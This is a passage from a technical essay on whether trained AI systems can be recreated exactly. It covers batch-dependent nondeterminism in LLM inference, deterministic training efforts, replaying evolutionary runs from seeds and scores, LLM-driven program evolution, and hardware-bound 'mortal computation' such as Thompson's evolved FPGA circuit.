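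Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

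The cause was the number of other people's requests that the server was handling at the same time, not their content. A server groups requests into batches to use its chips efficiently, and the batch size rises and falls with demand. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the subtotals, which can change the rounding. In the earlier example, a single core in a busy period adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right and gets 0.6000000000000001. In a quiet period, one core holds 0.1 while another adds 0.2 and 0.3, and the combined total is 0.6.

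Such a difference usually has no visible effect. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two leading candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap them. The model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that generating text with a language model normally involves no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first, and that a GPU repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives bitwise identical results. A server that received the same set of simultaneous requests would therefore give the same answers. The process is nondeterministic for the user because the user's record leaves out the other requests the server was handling. A provider that logged which requests were in each batch could in principle retrace an answer, so this gap in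 the record differs from the loss of a random outcome.

To remove the effect, the company rewrote the routines for three operations so that each request's sums were done in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention was the hardest of the three to rewrite. The usual method splits a long text into one equal share for each core that needs work, so the size of the shares changes with the load. The new method cuts pieces of a fixed length, so 1,000 stored tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical.

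The deterministic software was slower. On a smaller Qwen model with a single GPU, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention, which is still about 60% longer. Within two weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic version of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models. This version also accepts a seed for each request, so an answer generated above temperature zero can be repeated too.

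According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), batching can also make a text-to-image model on a GPU return different pictures for the same seed, and nobody seems to have evaluated an equivalent fix for such models.

### What a provider's customer can control

Most people use a large language model through a provider's interface and have no access to the server. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) name four sources of variation in responses to identical requests: the deliberate random choice of tokens, silent updates to the model, numerical rounding, and expert routing, in which some models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the first. The researchers conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a proprietary interface.

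Researchers cannot always set the temperature, or even find out what it was. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) could set it only for models whose interfaces accept it. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) queried six commercial systems on 1 September 2026 without specifying a temperature or a seed, and had to record the providers' defaults as "unknown". Setting a seed may not work either. According to a personal blog post, tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026), some services try to honour a seed without guaranteeing it, and others accept it but ignore it without returning an error.

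A customer can save the prompt, the settings, the date, the returned model name and the full answer, but the provider controls the batch size, the chips, the routing and the timing of updates. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments with temperature zero and fixed seeds. Models behind commercial interfaces reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on the experimenters' own machines. Batching probably accounts for much of that gap, since a local user's prompts are not batched with other people's, though unannounced updates could also contribute.

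The variation affects accuracy as well as wording. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that accuracy varied by up to 15% from run to run when five hosted models each attempted eight tasks ten times under supposedly deterministic settings. Coqueret and colleagues advise researchers to treat a model's output as one draw from a distribution instead of a fixed measurement, which applies the statistical standard of reproducibility to outputs.

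Running published weights on one's own machine gives more control, though they add that the result still depends on the complete hardware and software.

### Many machines, some of them faulty

Recreating a model means repeating its training. A large training run is harder to repeat than an answer from a finished model because it uses many machines for weeks.

Machines break down during training, and the run may have to continue on fewer of them. With conventional software, this changes which examples the network sees next. Donaghy and colleagues explain that each machine normally shuffles and fetches its own share of the data with its own random number generator, so the order of the batches depends on how many machines take part. They instead define one master sequence of numbered text blocks before dividing it among the machines. With eight machines, block 10 goes to machine 2, because 10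 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. With six, it goes to machine 4. The network receives the same blocks at the same training step in both cases.

A recorded seed does not determine how sums are rounded. The machines add up their gradients at every step, and changing the number of machines changes how the sum is grouped, which can change the rounding. The replay procedure in *OPEN-1B* therefore takes the number of machines as one of its inputs. To retrace a run that lost two machines on its ninth day, someone would need to know about the loss and when it happened.

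Hardware faults are harder to record because the machine may not report them. In silent data corruption, a defective chip occasionally returns a wrong number without any error signal, and the program continues with that number, which enters the weights. A replay on working chips will calculate the right number and so fail to recreate the system. Of all the events inside a digital computer, this one fits premise 3 best because it is physical, may never happen again, and by default goes unnoticed.

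If an engineer saves the full training state after a fault corrupts the weights, a replay can start from that checkpoint, and the fault prevents only one stretch of the run from being recreated. Repeating that stretch also shows that something went wrong, provided the arithmetic is deterministic, because the two runs should then agree in every bit and a mismatch points to a bad chip or a bug. If rounding already makes every run differ, a small corruption looks like the usual variation.

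### Developers who train deterministically

Google's engineers could restart PaLM, a 2022 language model, from a checkpoint and reproduce its training bit for bit. A year later, Google used deterministic replay to find faulty chips when training the first Gemini models. These were among the largest models of their time, so scale alone did not rule out exact repetition.

A newer example is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model with published weights. DeepSeek wrote its own deterministic, batch-invariant routines so that the model's computations would match bit for bit across pre-training, later training and use. It reports "minimal performance overhead" and says that the routines help with debugging and stability. This is DeepSeek's own account, and outsiders can't test it by repeating the training run because they have the weights but not the full training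 record. Still, a company under commercial pressure probably wouldn't build such routines if their overhead were close to the 60% that Thinking Machines Lab first measured.

Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to eliminate rounding differences. When a language model learns from scores, one program usually generates the answers and another calculates the changes to the weights. The two programs round differently, so the model is in effect trained on answers that a slightly different model wrote. Thinking Machines Lab tested three ways of handling this mismatch while training a model with about eight billion weights on mathematics problems. When the lab made no adjustment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the lab made the two programs agree in every bit, but a standard statistical correction also worked.

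But the exact version is better than the correction for recreating a system. In reinforcement learning, each generated answer becomes training data, so a token that changes because of batch size can alter everything the model learns afterwards. Feng and colleagues found that such training is very sensitive to rounding. LMSYS has combined its deterministic server with matching training software to make whole reinforcement-learning runs repeatable. *Detent* (2026) lists four other efforts to make the generating and training programs give bit-identical results, and presents a way to do this at close to normal speed when a model spans several GPUs.

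*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that bit-exact reproducibility is a "tractable engineering problem", not a fundamental limit. It relies on experiments with finished models, which alone would not show that training is reproducible, but the training systems support the same conclusion. On ordinary digital hardware, then, premise 3 mostly describes a decision that somebody made, and that decision is often irreversible. If a developer used racing additions and kept no log of machine failures, nobody can recover the order of the sums, so the premise may well be true of a great many models already in use.

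### Moving to a different kind of chip

All of these systems repeat a run on the same kind of hardware. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on automatically writing batch-invariant routines, defines batch invariance for one fixed hardware and software environment. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different GPU or software version may give a different value. This matters when the original machines are gone or the person repeating the run never had them.

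Marin is a family of language models whose data and recipes are public. Levanter, the software that trained them, is designed to give identical results when a run stops and resumes on the same type of chip. Donaghy and colleagues still list Marin among the models that are not fully reproducible, along with OLMo, Apertus and Pythia, because someone who follows the recipe on other equipment will end up with slightly different weights.

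The same seed produces three different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each comes with its own generator. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, the way random numbers are assigned can change with the size of the calculation. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn replaced these generators with one that calculates the *i*th number directly from the seed and *i*, so the numbers don't depend on which chip calculates them or in what order.

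They handled rounding similarly, following their general rule that every machine must match the behaviour of the least capable one. Every chip must add numbers in the same prescribed order and compute *a* × *b* + *c* as two instructions. Because Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, the other chips must do so too.

They used this system to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 GPUs for about a month. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so others can check the run one step at a time on a laptop or a home GPU. Replaying the whole run on one such machine would take too long.

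Standard software on the same 48 GPUs would have processed the text about five times as fast. That comparison leaves out the digital fingerprints of the weights that the released run computed at every step, and with those the factor is closer to seven. Storing numbers in eight bits during much of the arithmetic kept the slowdown from being even larger, but after 400 billion tokens the loss had drifted about 0.2 nats away from that of a conventional 16-bit run. Because training was so slow, the researchers trained Open-1B on roughly a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 model received, and it scores lower on standard tests.

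Open-1B shows that a training run can be reproduced exactly on chips from different makers, at least for a small model. The method supports NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and common processors, but not Google's TPUs, which were used to train PaLM and Gemini. Nobody has demonstrated it on a model hundreds of times larger, where a fivefold slowdown would cost far more than most developers would pay for a record of the run. The authors expect to reduce the slowdown, mainly by computing the fingerprints on the GPU.

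### Irrepeatability as a step towards life

Some researchers don't want to remove the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) make a more developed case in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a paper from artificial life, a field that tries to understand living things by building systems that resemble them. Tom Froese, a co-author, had argued earlier that a computer program can't care about anything because it has nothing to lose. Anyone can switch it off and restart it in the same state, which makes it "immortal" in a way that no animal is.

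Karelin and colleagues think that large language models may be irreproducible even when the random seed is recorded. Rounding errors and the unpredictable order of parallel computations create small differences, which the network magnifies until each conversation follows a path that can't be retraced. They call such a process "mortal". They argue that an organism finds meaning in the world because its existence is at risk, and that meaning can't affect a system's behaviour if that behaviour is fixed in advance. Unrepeatable dynamics would then be one ingredient of lifelike autonomy. They also suggest that models may owe some of their abilities to this noise, as robots in the 1990s coped better with the real world when their designers had added noise to the simulations in which they evolved.

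They propose a test that randomness alone does not satisfy. The system must be unpredictable in a way that nobody can remove, and its behaviour must remain meaningful and suited to the context. A system fails the test if someone can remove its randomness without affecting how it behaves.

Language models probably fail this test. Thinking Machines Lab had removed the variation three weeks before the paper appeared in a public archive, and the model still wrote about Feynman. The lab didn't measure the model's ability before and after, so it may have missed a subtle loss. But the batch-invariant routines perform the same mathematics in a fixed order, and it would be surprising if a model's competence depended on rounding differences. The unpredictability came from other customers' requests, which were definite but invisible to the user, so it wasn't intrinsic either.

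The comparison with noisy robot simulations also counts against the conclusion. Noise in training can help a robot learn, but it helps just as much when a seeded generator produces it and someone records it, so its usefulness doesn't depend on whether it can be reproduced.

Mortality seems the wrong word as well. An operator who can't retrace a conversation can still save its text, copy the weights and continue from the same point on another machine, so very little is at risk in the sense Froese's earlier argument required. Karelin and colleagues could reply that meaning needs real openness in the physical world, even if engineers can copy the system. That is a claim about free will and the nature of life, and bit-for-bit comparisons of server output can't settle it. Their argument is stronger for hardware in which the program can't be separated from the physical device, which they discuss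 as "mortal computation", because that program can't be copied either.

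## Whether an evolved system could be evolved again

Biologists have long argued about whether evolution would take the same course if it started again, and the evidence shows that small accidents can change the outcome. On a computer, a complete record of such accidents can be short. This applies to systems produced by evolutionary algorithms, which may seem harder to recreate than gradient-trained networks because the algorithms imitate natural evolution.

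### One generation

Suppose a program is evolving a population of ten controllers for a simulated walking robot. In each generation, every controller drives the robot for a minute, and its score is the distance the robot covers. The program then picks a parent at random ten times, favouring controllers with high scores. Each time, it copies the parent and randomly changes a few of the copy's weights. The ten copies form the next generation.

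Chance determines which weights change and which controllers become parents. If all ten controllers have the same score, each has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of leaving no copies, so the population loses about a third of its variants for reasons unrelated to walking. Biologists call this drift, and it is strongest in small populations. Selection only partly protects a good variant. In a large population of constant size with randomly drawn parents, a new variant that leaves 1.1 copies on average, while the others leave 1, still dies out more than 80% of the time.

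The scores can be noisy too. If the simulated ground varies at random, a worse controller may win because it had easier ground. In some algorithms the score depends on rivals, for example when game-playing programs in the population play each other, so the same program can do well in one generation and badly in the next.

In a simulation, a recorded seed is enough to repeat all these random events. Physical trials can also depend on the hardware. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip, and it came to depend on that chip's quirks. Rounding can matter less in evolution than in gradient training, where a difference in the last digit directly changes the weights. Many evolutionary algorithms use only the order of the scores, which a tiny difference can change only if two candidates are nearly tied.

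### Why the order of changes matters

If every change adds a fixed amount to the score, a population can acquire the changes in any order and reach the same result. History matters when changes interact. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes the case of a mutation that helps only if certain earlier mutations are already present.

A small example shows the effect. A design can have any combination of three changes, A, B and C, with these scores:

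| Changes present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 12 |
| B | 9 |
| C | 10 |
| A and C | 12 |
| B and C | 15 |
| A and B, with or without C | 8 |

In each generation, the program adds or removes one change at random and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one. A run that adds A gets stuck at 12, because every route from there to 15 first lowers the score. To reach 15, a run has to add C, which doesn't affect the score, and then B, before it adds A.

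Let *p* be the chance of reaching 15 from the start, and *q* the chance once C is present. At the start the program accepts only A or C, which are equally likely, so *p* = *q*/2. With C present, it can add A (which makes 15 unreachable), add B (which succeeds) or remove C, so *q* = (0 + 1 + *p*)/3. The solution is *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.4. Adding C therefore doubles the chance of the best result, even though it doesn't change the score.

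### Replaying life's tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything after it and letting the tape run again. He expected "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*), and he called this contingency.

*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes two meanings of "contingency". An outcome may depend on an earlier state, or the same state may lead to different outcomes. In the example above, a run that has A can't reach 15. This is dependence on an earlier state, and it holds even if the seed is fixed. But two runs that start from the same design can end at different scores only if their random choices differ. If someone has recorded those choices, neither kind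 of contingency prevents the run from being recreated.

The best-known experimental evidence comes from the microbiologist Richard Lenski. In 1988 he founded twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to investigate historical contingency (Blount, Borland and Lenski 2008, *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*). The bacteria live in a liquid that contains a little glucose and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. The populations had passed 50,000 generations by 2011 (Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*).

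After 15 years, cells in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to consume the citrate. It was still the only such population after 30 years, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018). Minnich and Hovde, two critics of the usual interpretation, say in their letter *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that Lenski had thought all the populations were following a uniform path until the citrate users appeared.

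The ability to use citrate may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have depended on something that had already happened in that population. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so Zachary Blount could test this by growing bacteria from different points in the population's past. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that he did this in three experiments, with samples from the original ancestor to the latest generation. In all three, citrate users evolved much more often from later samples than from earlier ones.

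If the ability had required only a single rare mutation, it would have been equally likely to evolve from any sample. Something in the population's history must therefore have made it easier to evolve, as C did in the small example. Ten years later, Leon and colleagues wrote that the full set of genetic or ecological events behind this was still unknown.

In these experiments, which biologists call replays, Blount restored a saved state and let new mutations occur. He could not retrace the original events, because nobody knew which mutation had occurred in which cell or could have made the same mutations happen again. Feng and colleagues did something similar when they continued training a half-trained language model with different random choices. The results of replays can still help explain a particular event. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) used the same approach in *Replaying Evolution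 to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* to investigate why the bacteria that couldn't eat citrate died out after living alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations.

Other evidence makes evolution look more repeatable. The 2010 paper *Evolution* argues that evolution is predictable, noting that bacteria and archaea, two separate groups of microbes, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* found both extreme parallelism between populations and frequent contingency. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that history affected the viruses' genes but not their traits. This resembles two neural networks with different weights but the same outputs, so whether evolution repeats itself depends partly on what counts as the same.

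Living populations fit premises 1 to 3 better than anything that runs on a digital computer. Chance shapes them, early accidents can have large effects, and most of those accidents leave no usable record. But premise 3 holds because cells don't record their mutations, and evolution as a method doesn't depend on that.

### Exact and varied repetition

In digital evolution, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. An experimenter can save the whole population and the state of the random number generator. Resuming from this save produces exactly the same mutations, lineages and extinctions, provided the rest of the computation is deterministic. If the experimenter gives the generator a new seed, the same population undergoes different chance events, as in the kind of experiment Blount ran.

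If someone reran the small example a thousand times from the start with new seeds, about 200 runs would reach 15. About 400 would if the runs started from a saved copy that already had C, and none would if they started from one that had A. Comparing these counts would show how important C is without any theory of how the changes interact. Repeating a successful run with its original seed would show exactly when C arrived.

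Exact repetition also lets an experimenter remove a single mutation and see what would have happened without it. But if the program takes its random numbers from one long sequence, removing an event can shift every later number to a different use. All later mutations then change too, and the experimenter is comparing two unrelated histories. A generator that calculates each number from the seed and a label for the event avoids this problem, for the same reason that Donaghy and colleagues' generator gave every chip the same numbers.

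### Retracing a run from its scores

Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms that keep one set of weights, θ, instead of a varied population.

1. Generate *N* lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε*ₙ*, each as long as the list of weights.
2. Make *N* candidates with weights θ + σε*ᵢ*, where σ sets the size of the changes.
3. Test each candidate and give it a score *Fᵢ*.
4. Move θ towards the changes that scored well, by adding (α/*N*σ) × Σ *Fᵢ*ε*ᵢ*, where α is the step size.

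Suppose a network has a single weight, θ = 1, and there are two candidates, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. The random numbers are 0.5 and −1.2, so the candidates have weights of 1.05 and 0.88. If they score 3 and 1, the sum of each score times its random number is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.2 = 0.3, and θ moves to 1.015, closer to the better candidate.

The seed can produce 0.5 and −1.2 again at any time, so the scores are the only new information someone needs to retrace this generation. In a network with a billion weights, each list of random numbers has a billion entries, but the seed still generates them and each candidate still has only one score.

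Salimans, Ho and colleagues used this property to spread training over many machines in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The machines exchanged only scores, because each machine had the others' seeds and could rebuild all the random changes and calculate the same update. With 1,440 parallel workers, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. They wanted to send less data between machines, but the same seeds and scores would let another machine retrace the run years later.

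The record is very small. A run of 10,000 generations with 30 candidates each produces 300,000 scores, which take up 1.2 megabytes at four bytes each, whatever the size of the network. One master seed can generate all the others, but even storing a separate four-byte seed for every candidate adds only another 1.2 megabytes. A single checkpoint of a network with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Gradient training has no such short record of its updates, because each update contains a number for every weight.

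Retracing the run doesn't require testing the candidates again, because the accidents of a trial affect later weights only through its score. This is true whether the scores come from a robot on a muddy field or from a server whose rounding varies with other people's requests. The final weights can therefore be recreated even if the trials can't be repeated, which is a strong counterexample to premise 3.

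Retracing the run requires the exact starting weights, the original settings, the same random number generator and every digit of the scores. The arithmetic of the updates must also be identical, including the order in which the program adds the random changes.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory-saving method that stores only the random seeds. The program creates each candidate by adding random numbers directly to the model's weights, then regenerates the same numbers and subtracts them to restore the original weights. Because of rounding, subtraction doesn't always undo addition exactly. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 gives 0.10000000000000003. An exact replay may therefore have to repeat these additions and subtractions in their original order, even though it can skip the tests between them.

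Retracing a run shows that the final weights follow from the recorded scores, but it doesn't show that the scores were reported honestly. Anyone who doubts a score can rebuild that candidate from its seed and test it again, without retesting the other 299,999.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Salimans and colleagues worked with small networks, and for years many researchers doubted that the method could handle billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues used it on language models with up to eight billion weights and found that 30 candidates per generation were enough. A Qwen model with three billion weights solved 10% of a set of arithmetic puzzles before this training and 60.5% after. The best reinforcement-learning method they tried reached 32.5%.

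They also repeated some runs with four different seeds, this time rewarding a model for short answers. The average reward had a standard deviation of 0.004 in one setting and 0.008 in another, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for reinforcement learning. So even someone who had lost the seeds could expect another run to earn nearly the same reward. The runs varied more in how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model, with a standard deviation of about a quarter to a third of the average. Runs with similar rewards could therefore still differ somewhat in behaviour.

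Other researchers have since used the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it because the reward depends on comparing a model's answer with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer, which is awkward for ordinary gradient training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which saves memory and computation by building each random change from two much smaller tables of random numbers. One experiment used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 candidates per generation. At that size, the scores take about 4 megabytes per generation, or 42 gigabytes over 10,000 generations, so a very large population makes the record less compact.

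That language model stored its weights as eight-bit whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers are the same in any order as long as they stay within the computer's range, so a run that used only whole numbers would also avoid the rounding problem. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) tested a version of EGGROLL that needs one score per random change instead of two. Given the same amount of time, it did better than the original in eleven of fourteen experiments and significantly worse in none, with models of up to 14 billion weights.

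Seeds can also record a more traditional evolutionary algorithm, in which separate lineages survive or die out. If mutation is the only source of change, a surviving network is its first ancestor plus the mutations along its line of descent. A list of their seeds is then enough to rebuild it, without the scores that decided which lineages survived. For a lineage of 10,000 generations with one four-byte seed each, the list is 40 kilobytes.

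Evolutionary methods are therefore special mainly in that some of them are unusually easy to retrace, as long as someone can rerun the generator that produced the mutations.

### When a language model proposes the changes

In some recent systems, a language model replaces random mutation. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database, along with some others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with an edit to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, tests the new program automatically and stores it with its scores in the database, where it can become a parent. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same loop as a generator that introduces variation and an evaluator that measures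 fitness.

One AlphaEvolve search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for the previous 56 years. Chance affects which programs go into a prompt, sometimes how the prompt is worded, and what the language model replies. Many jobs also run at once, so a program whose test finishes slightly earlier can enter the database in time to influence the next prompt. With a fixed random seed for the selection step, the model's replies and the timing can still vary.

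Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve three times with different seeds on two kinds of mathematical problem and plotted the spread of scores. The scores measure how good the results were, not whether the runs found similar programs. That similarity hardly matters for the multiplication method, since anyone can check the method by algebra without knowing how the search went.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The new system uses tests instead of proof. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records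 of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), stays the same throughout.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, the score reached just 23%. A temporary setback can apparently lead to a later gain, so the particular history matters here too.

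Zhang and colleagues ran the system three times on another set of programming tasks, Polyglot. The average score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3%, and they call the results "consistent and reproducible". That is a fair description of the scores, though three runs are few. The runs may still have produced different agents, and the researchers say that different ways of building the same feature can perform very differently. Repeating the SWE-bench run would take about two weeks and cost a lot in model provider fees.

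*Habitats* (2026) uses a language model, Google's Gemini, to evolve the goals of simulated agents. The paper provides the three seeds that control the simulations and the agents' exploration, but Gemini, which writes the changes, was run without a seed. Complete runs may therefore not be exactly reproducible, as the paper acknowledges.

The remedy is to save the proposals, so that a replay can insert each recorded edit where the original run called the language model. The replay also needs the recorded parent choices and scores. Scores can vary between runs because the agents being tested also use language models. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, but 5,000 proposals of 10 kilobytes each would take up only 50 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish their full logs, including prompts, settings and every code change.

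Without such a log, recreating the run depends on the language model still being available and giving the same replies. A provider can change or withdraw a model at any time, and its successor will propose different edits. The problem also affects later systems of this kind, such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes that system as guiding its search by the performance of whole family lines, so a different edit early in a run could change which line the search favours afterwards.

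A perfect log lets someone retrace the run that happened, but not restart it from the fortieth agent with new random choices to see how often the same improvement appears. That would be the equivalent of Blount's experiment, and it requires the original model as the source of variation. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, can run on models with published weights. Anyone who keeps a copy of those weights can retrace or restart a run long after the developer has moved on to another model.

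## Copying the finished system instead of recreating it

Anyone with access to a digital model's weights can copy them, even if nobody can reproduce the training run that produced them. This is the strongest objection to the argument for worry, because someone who makes it can accept premises 1 to 3 and step 4 and still deny that they matter for auditing. A model with eight billion weights fits in a 16-gigabyte file, which a fast office connection can transfer in a few minutes.

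An auditor with a copy of the model file can test the system itself. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example, the revealing test used ten applicants, but an auditor with a copy could use ten thousand, change one detail of each application at a time, and run new tests a year later. The auditor can also reset the model to the same state before every test, which nobody can do with a human loan officer. The copy has to include the software around the weights, such as filters and standing instructions, and rounding may still vary with the hardware, but these problems are small compared with the difficulty of repeating a training run.

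The copy doesn't show how the company trained the system. It also doesn't prove that this file made the disputed decision, since a company could hand over a newer version. A digital fingerprint of the weights, logged with each decision, would show whether the file is the same one, without any retraining.

Copying is also impossible if the file is lost or its owner withholds it. Recreating the system would seldom help in these cases, though it could in theory. A company that refuses to share its weights is unlikely to share the training data and logs that an outsider would need to rebuild them. A developer careful enough to keep a complete training log could usually have kept the weights too, since storing them costs far less than training again.

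So for digital models, the objection largely defeats premise 5 when the audit concerns behaviour. But the objection depends on the finished system being a file, and some learned systems are not files.

### The circuit that fitted one chip

The classic example is the circuit Adrian Thompson evolved to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). Ideally, it would output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

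Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose components and connections the user sets by loading a string of bits. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours. He used a 10 × 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The task would have been easy with a clock, but he provided neither a clock nor any timing components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times as long. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not do the task.

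The evolutionary algorithm began with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in shuffled order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged to the next generation. The other 49 strings were offspring of parents chosen by rank, and each offspring had an average of 2.7 mutated bits. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 2,800 it was nearly right, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

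To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. He could freeze all but 32 of the 100 without breaking it. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, so the circuit diagram gave them no way to affect it, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Evolution had selected for the transistors' actual physical behaviour, not just their intended function as logic gates.

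The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that it was exposed to during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker.

He then loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model. It failed completely in a digital simulation and in a version built from separate small chips.

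The 1,800 bits are as easy to copy as any other file. Someone with the seed and the recorded scores could even recreate them without the chip, as with the evolution strategies described earlier. But the bits are only part of the system, and the rest is a particular chip.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern FPGAs of the same model, in the same indoor conditions. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the chips, a spread of about 6%. Digital circuits with a clock are designed to tolerate such differences, but these differences directly affect a circuit that keeps time by its own delays. Whitley and colleagues also report that this kind of experiment stopped for years because Xilinx discontinued Thompson's chip and manufacturers stopped documenting how the bits configured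 their newer ones.

The remedy Thompson proposed in his original paper was to test every candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly on the others. He later built a controlled environment for such tests, called the Evolvatron. If the method works, the resulting circuit can be copied to new chips, but it loses any advantage it could have gained from the quirks of a single chip.

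### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, named the general idea "mortal computation" in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his definition. If a system learns by using unknown properties of its own hardware, the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", and the computation is mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal because the same weights will run on another machine.

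Suppose someone builds the two-weight network from earlier as an analogue device with two knobs, one for *a* and one for *b*, and manufacturing flaws make the first knob deliver 10% more than its setting and the second 20% more. The device then multiplies its input by 1.32*ab*. Training on the device itself would bring this factor to 1 by finding settings whose product is about 0.76, without anyone having to know about the flaws. But on a second device, whose knobs each deliver 10% less than their settings, the same settings would return only 61% of the input. An engineer could measure and correct the errors of two knobs, but doing this for a billion knobs that also affect one another could be harder than training the second device from scratch.

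Such hardware is attractive because it is efficient. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the efficiency comes from letting the physics of a device do the calculation instead of imitating it digitally, and that this exposes the calculation to manufacturing variation. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) presents a learning method that might suit analogue chips, and accepts the drawback that the learned knowledge disappears when the hardware fails.

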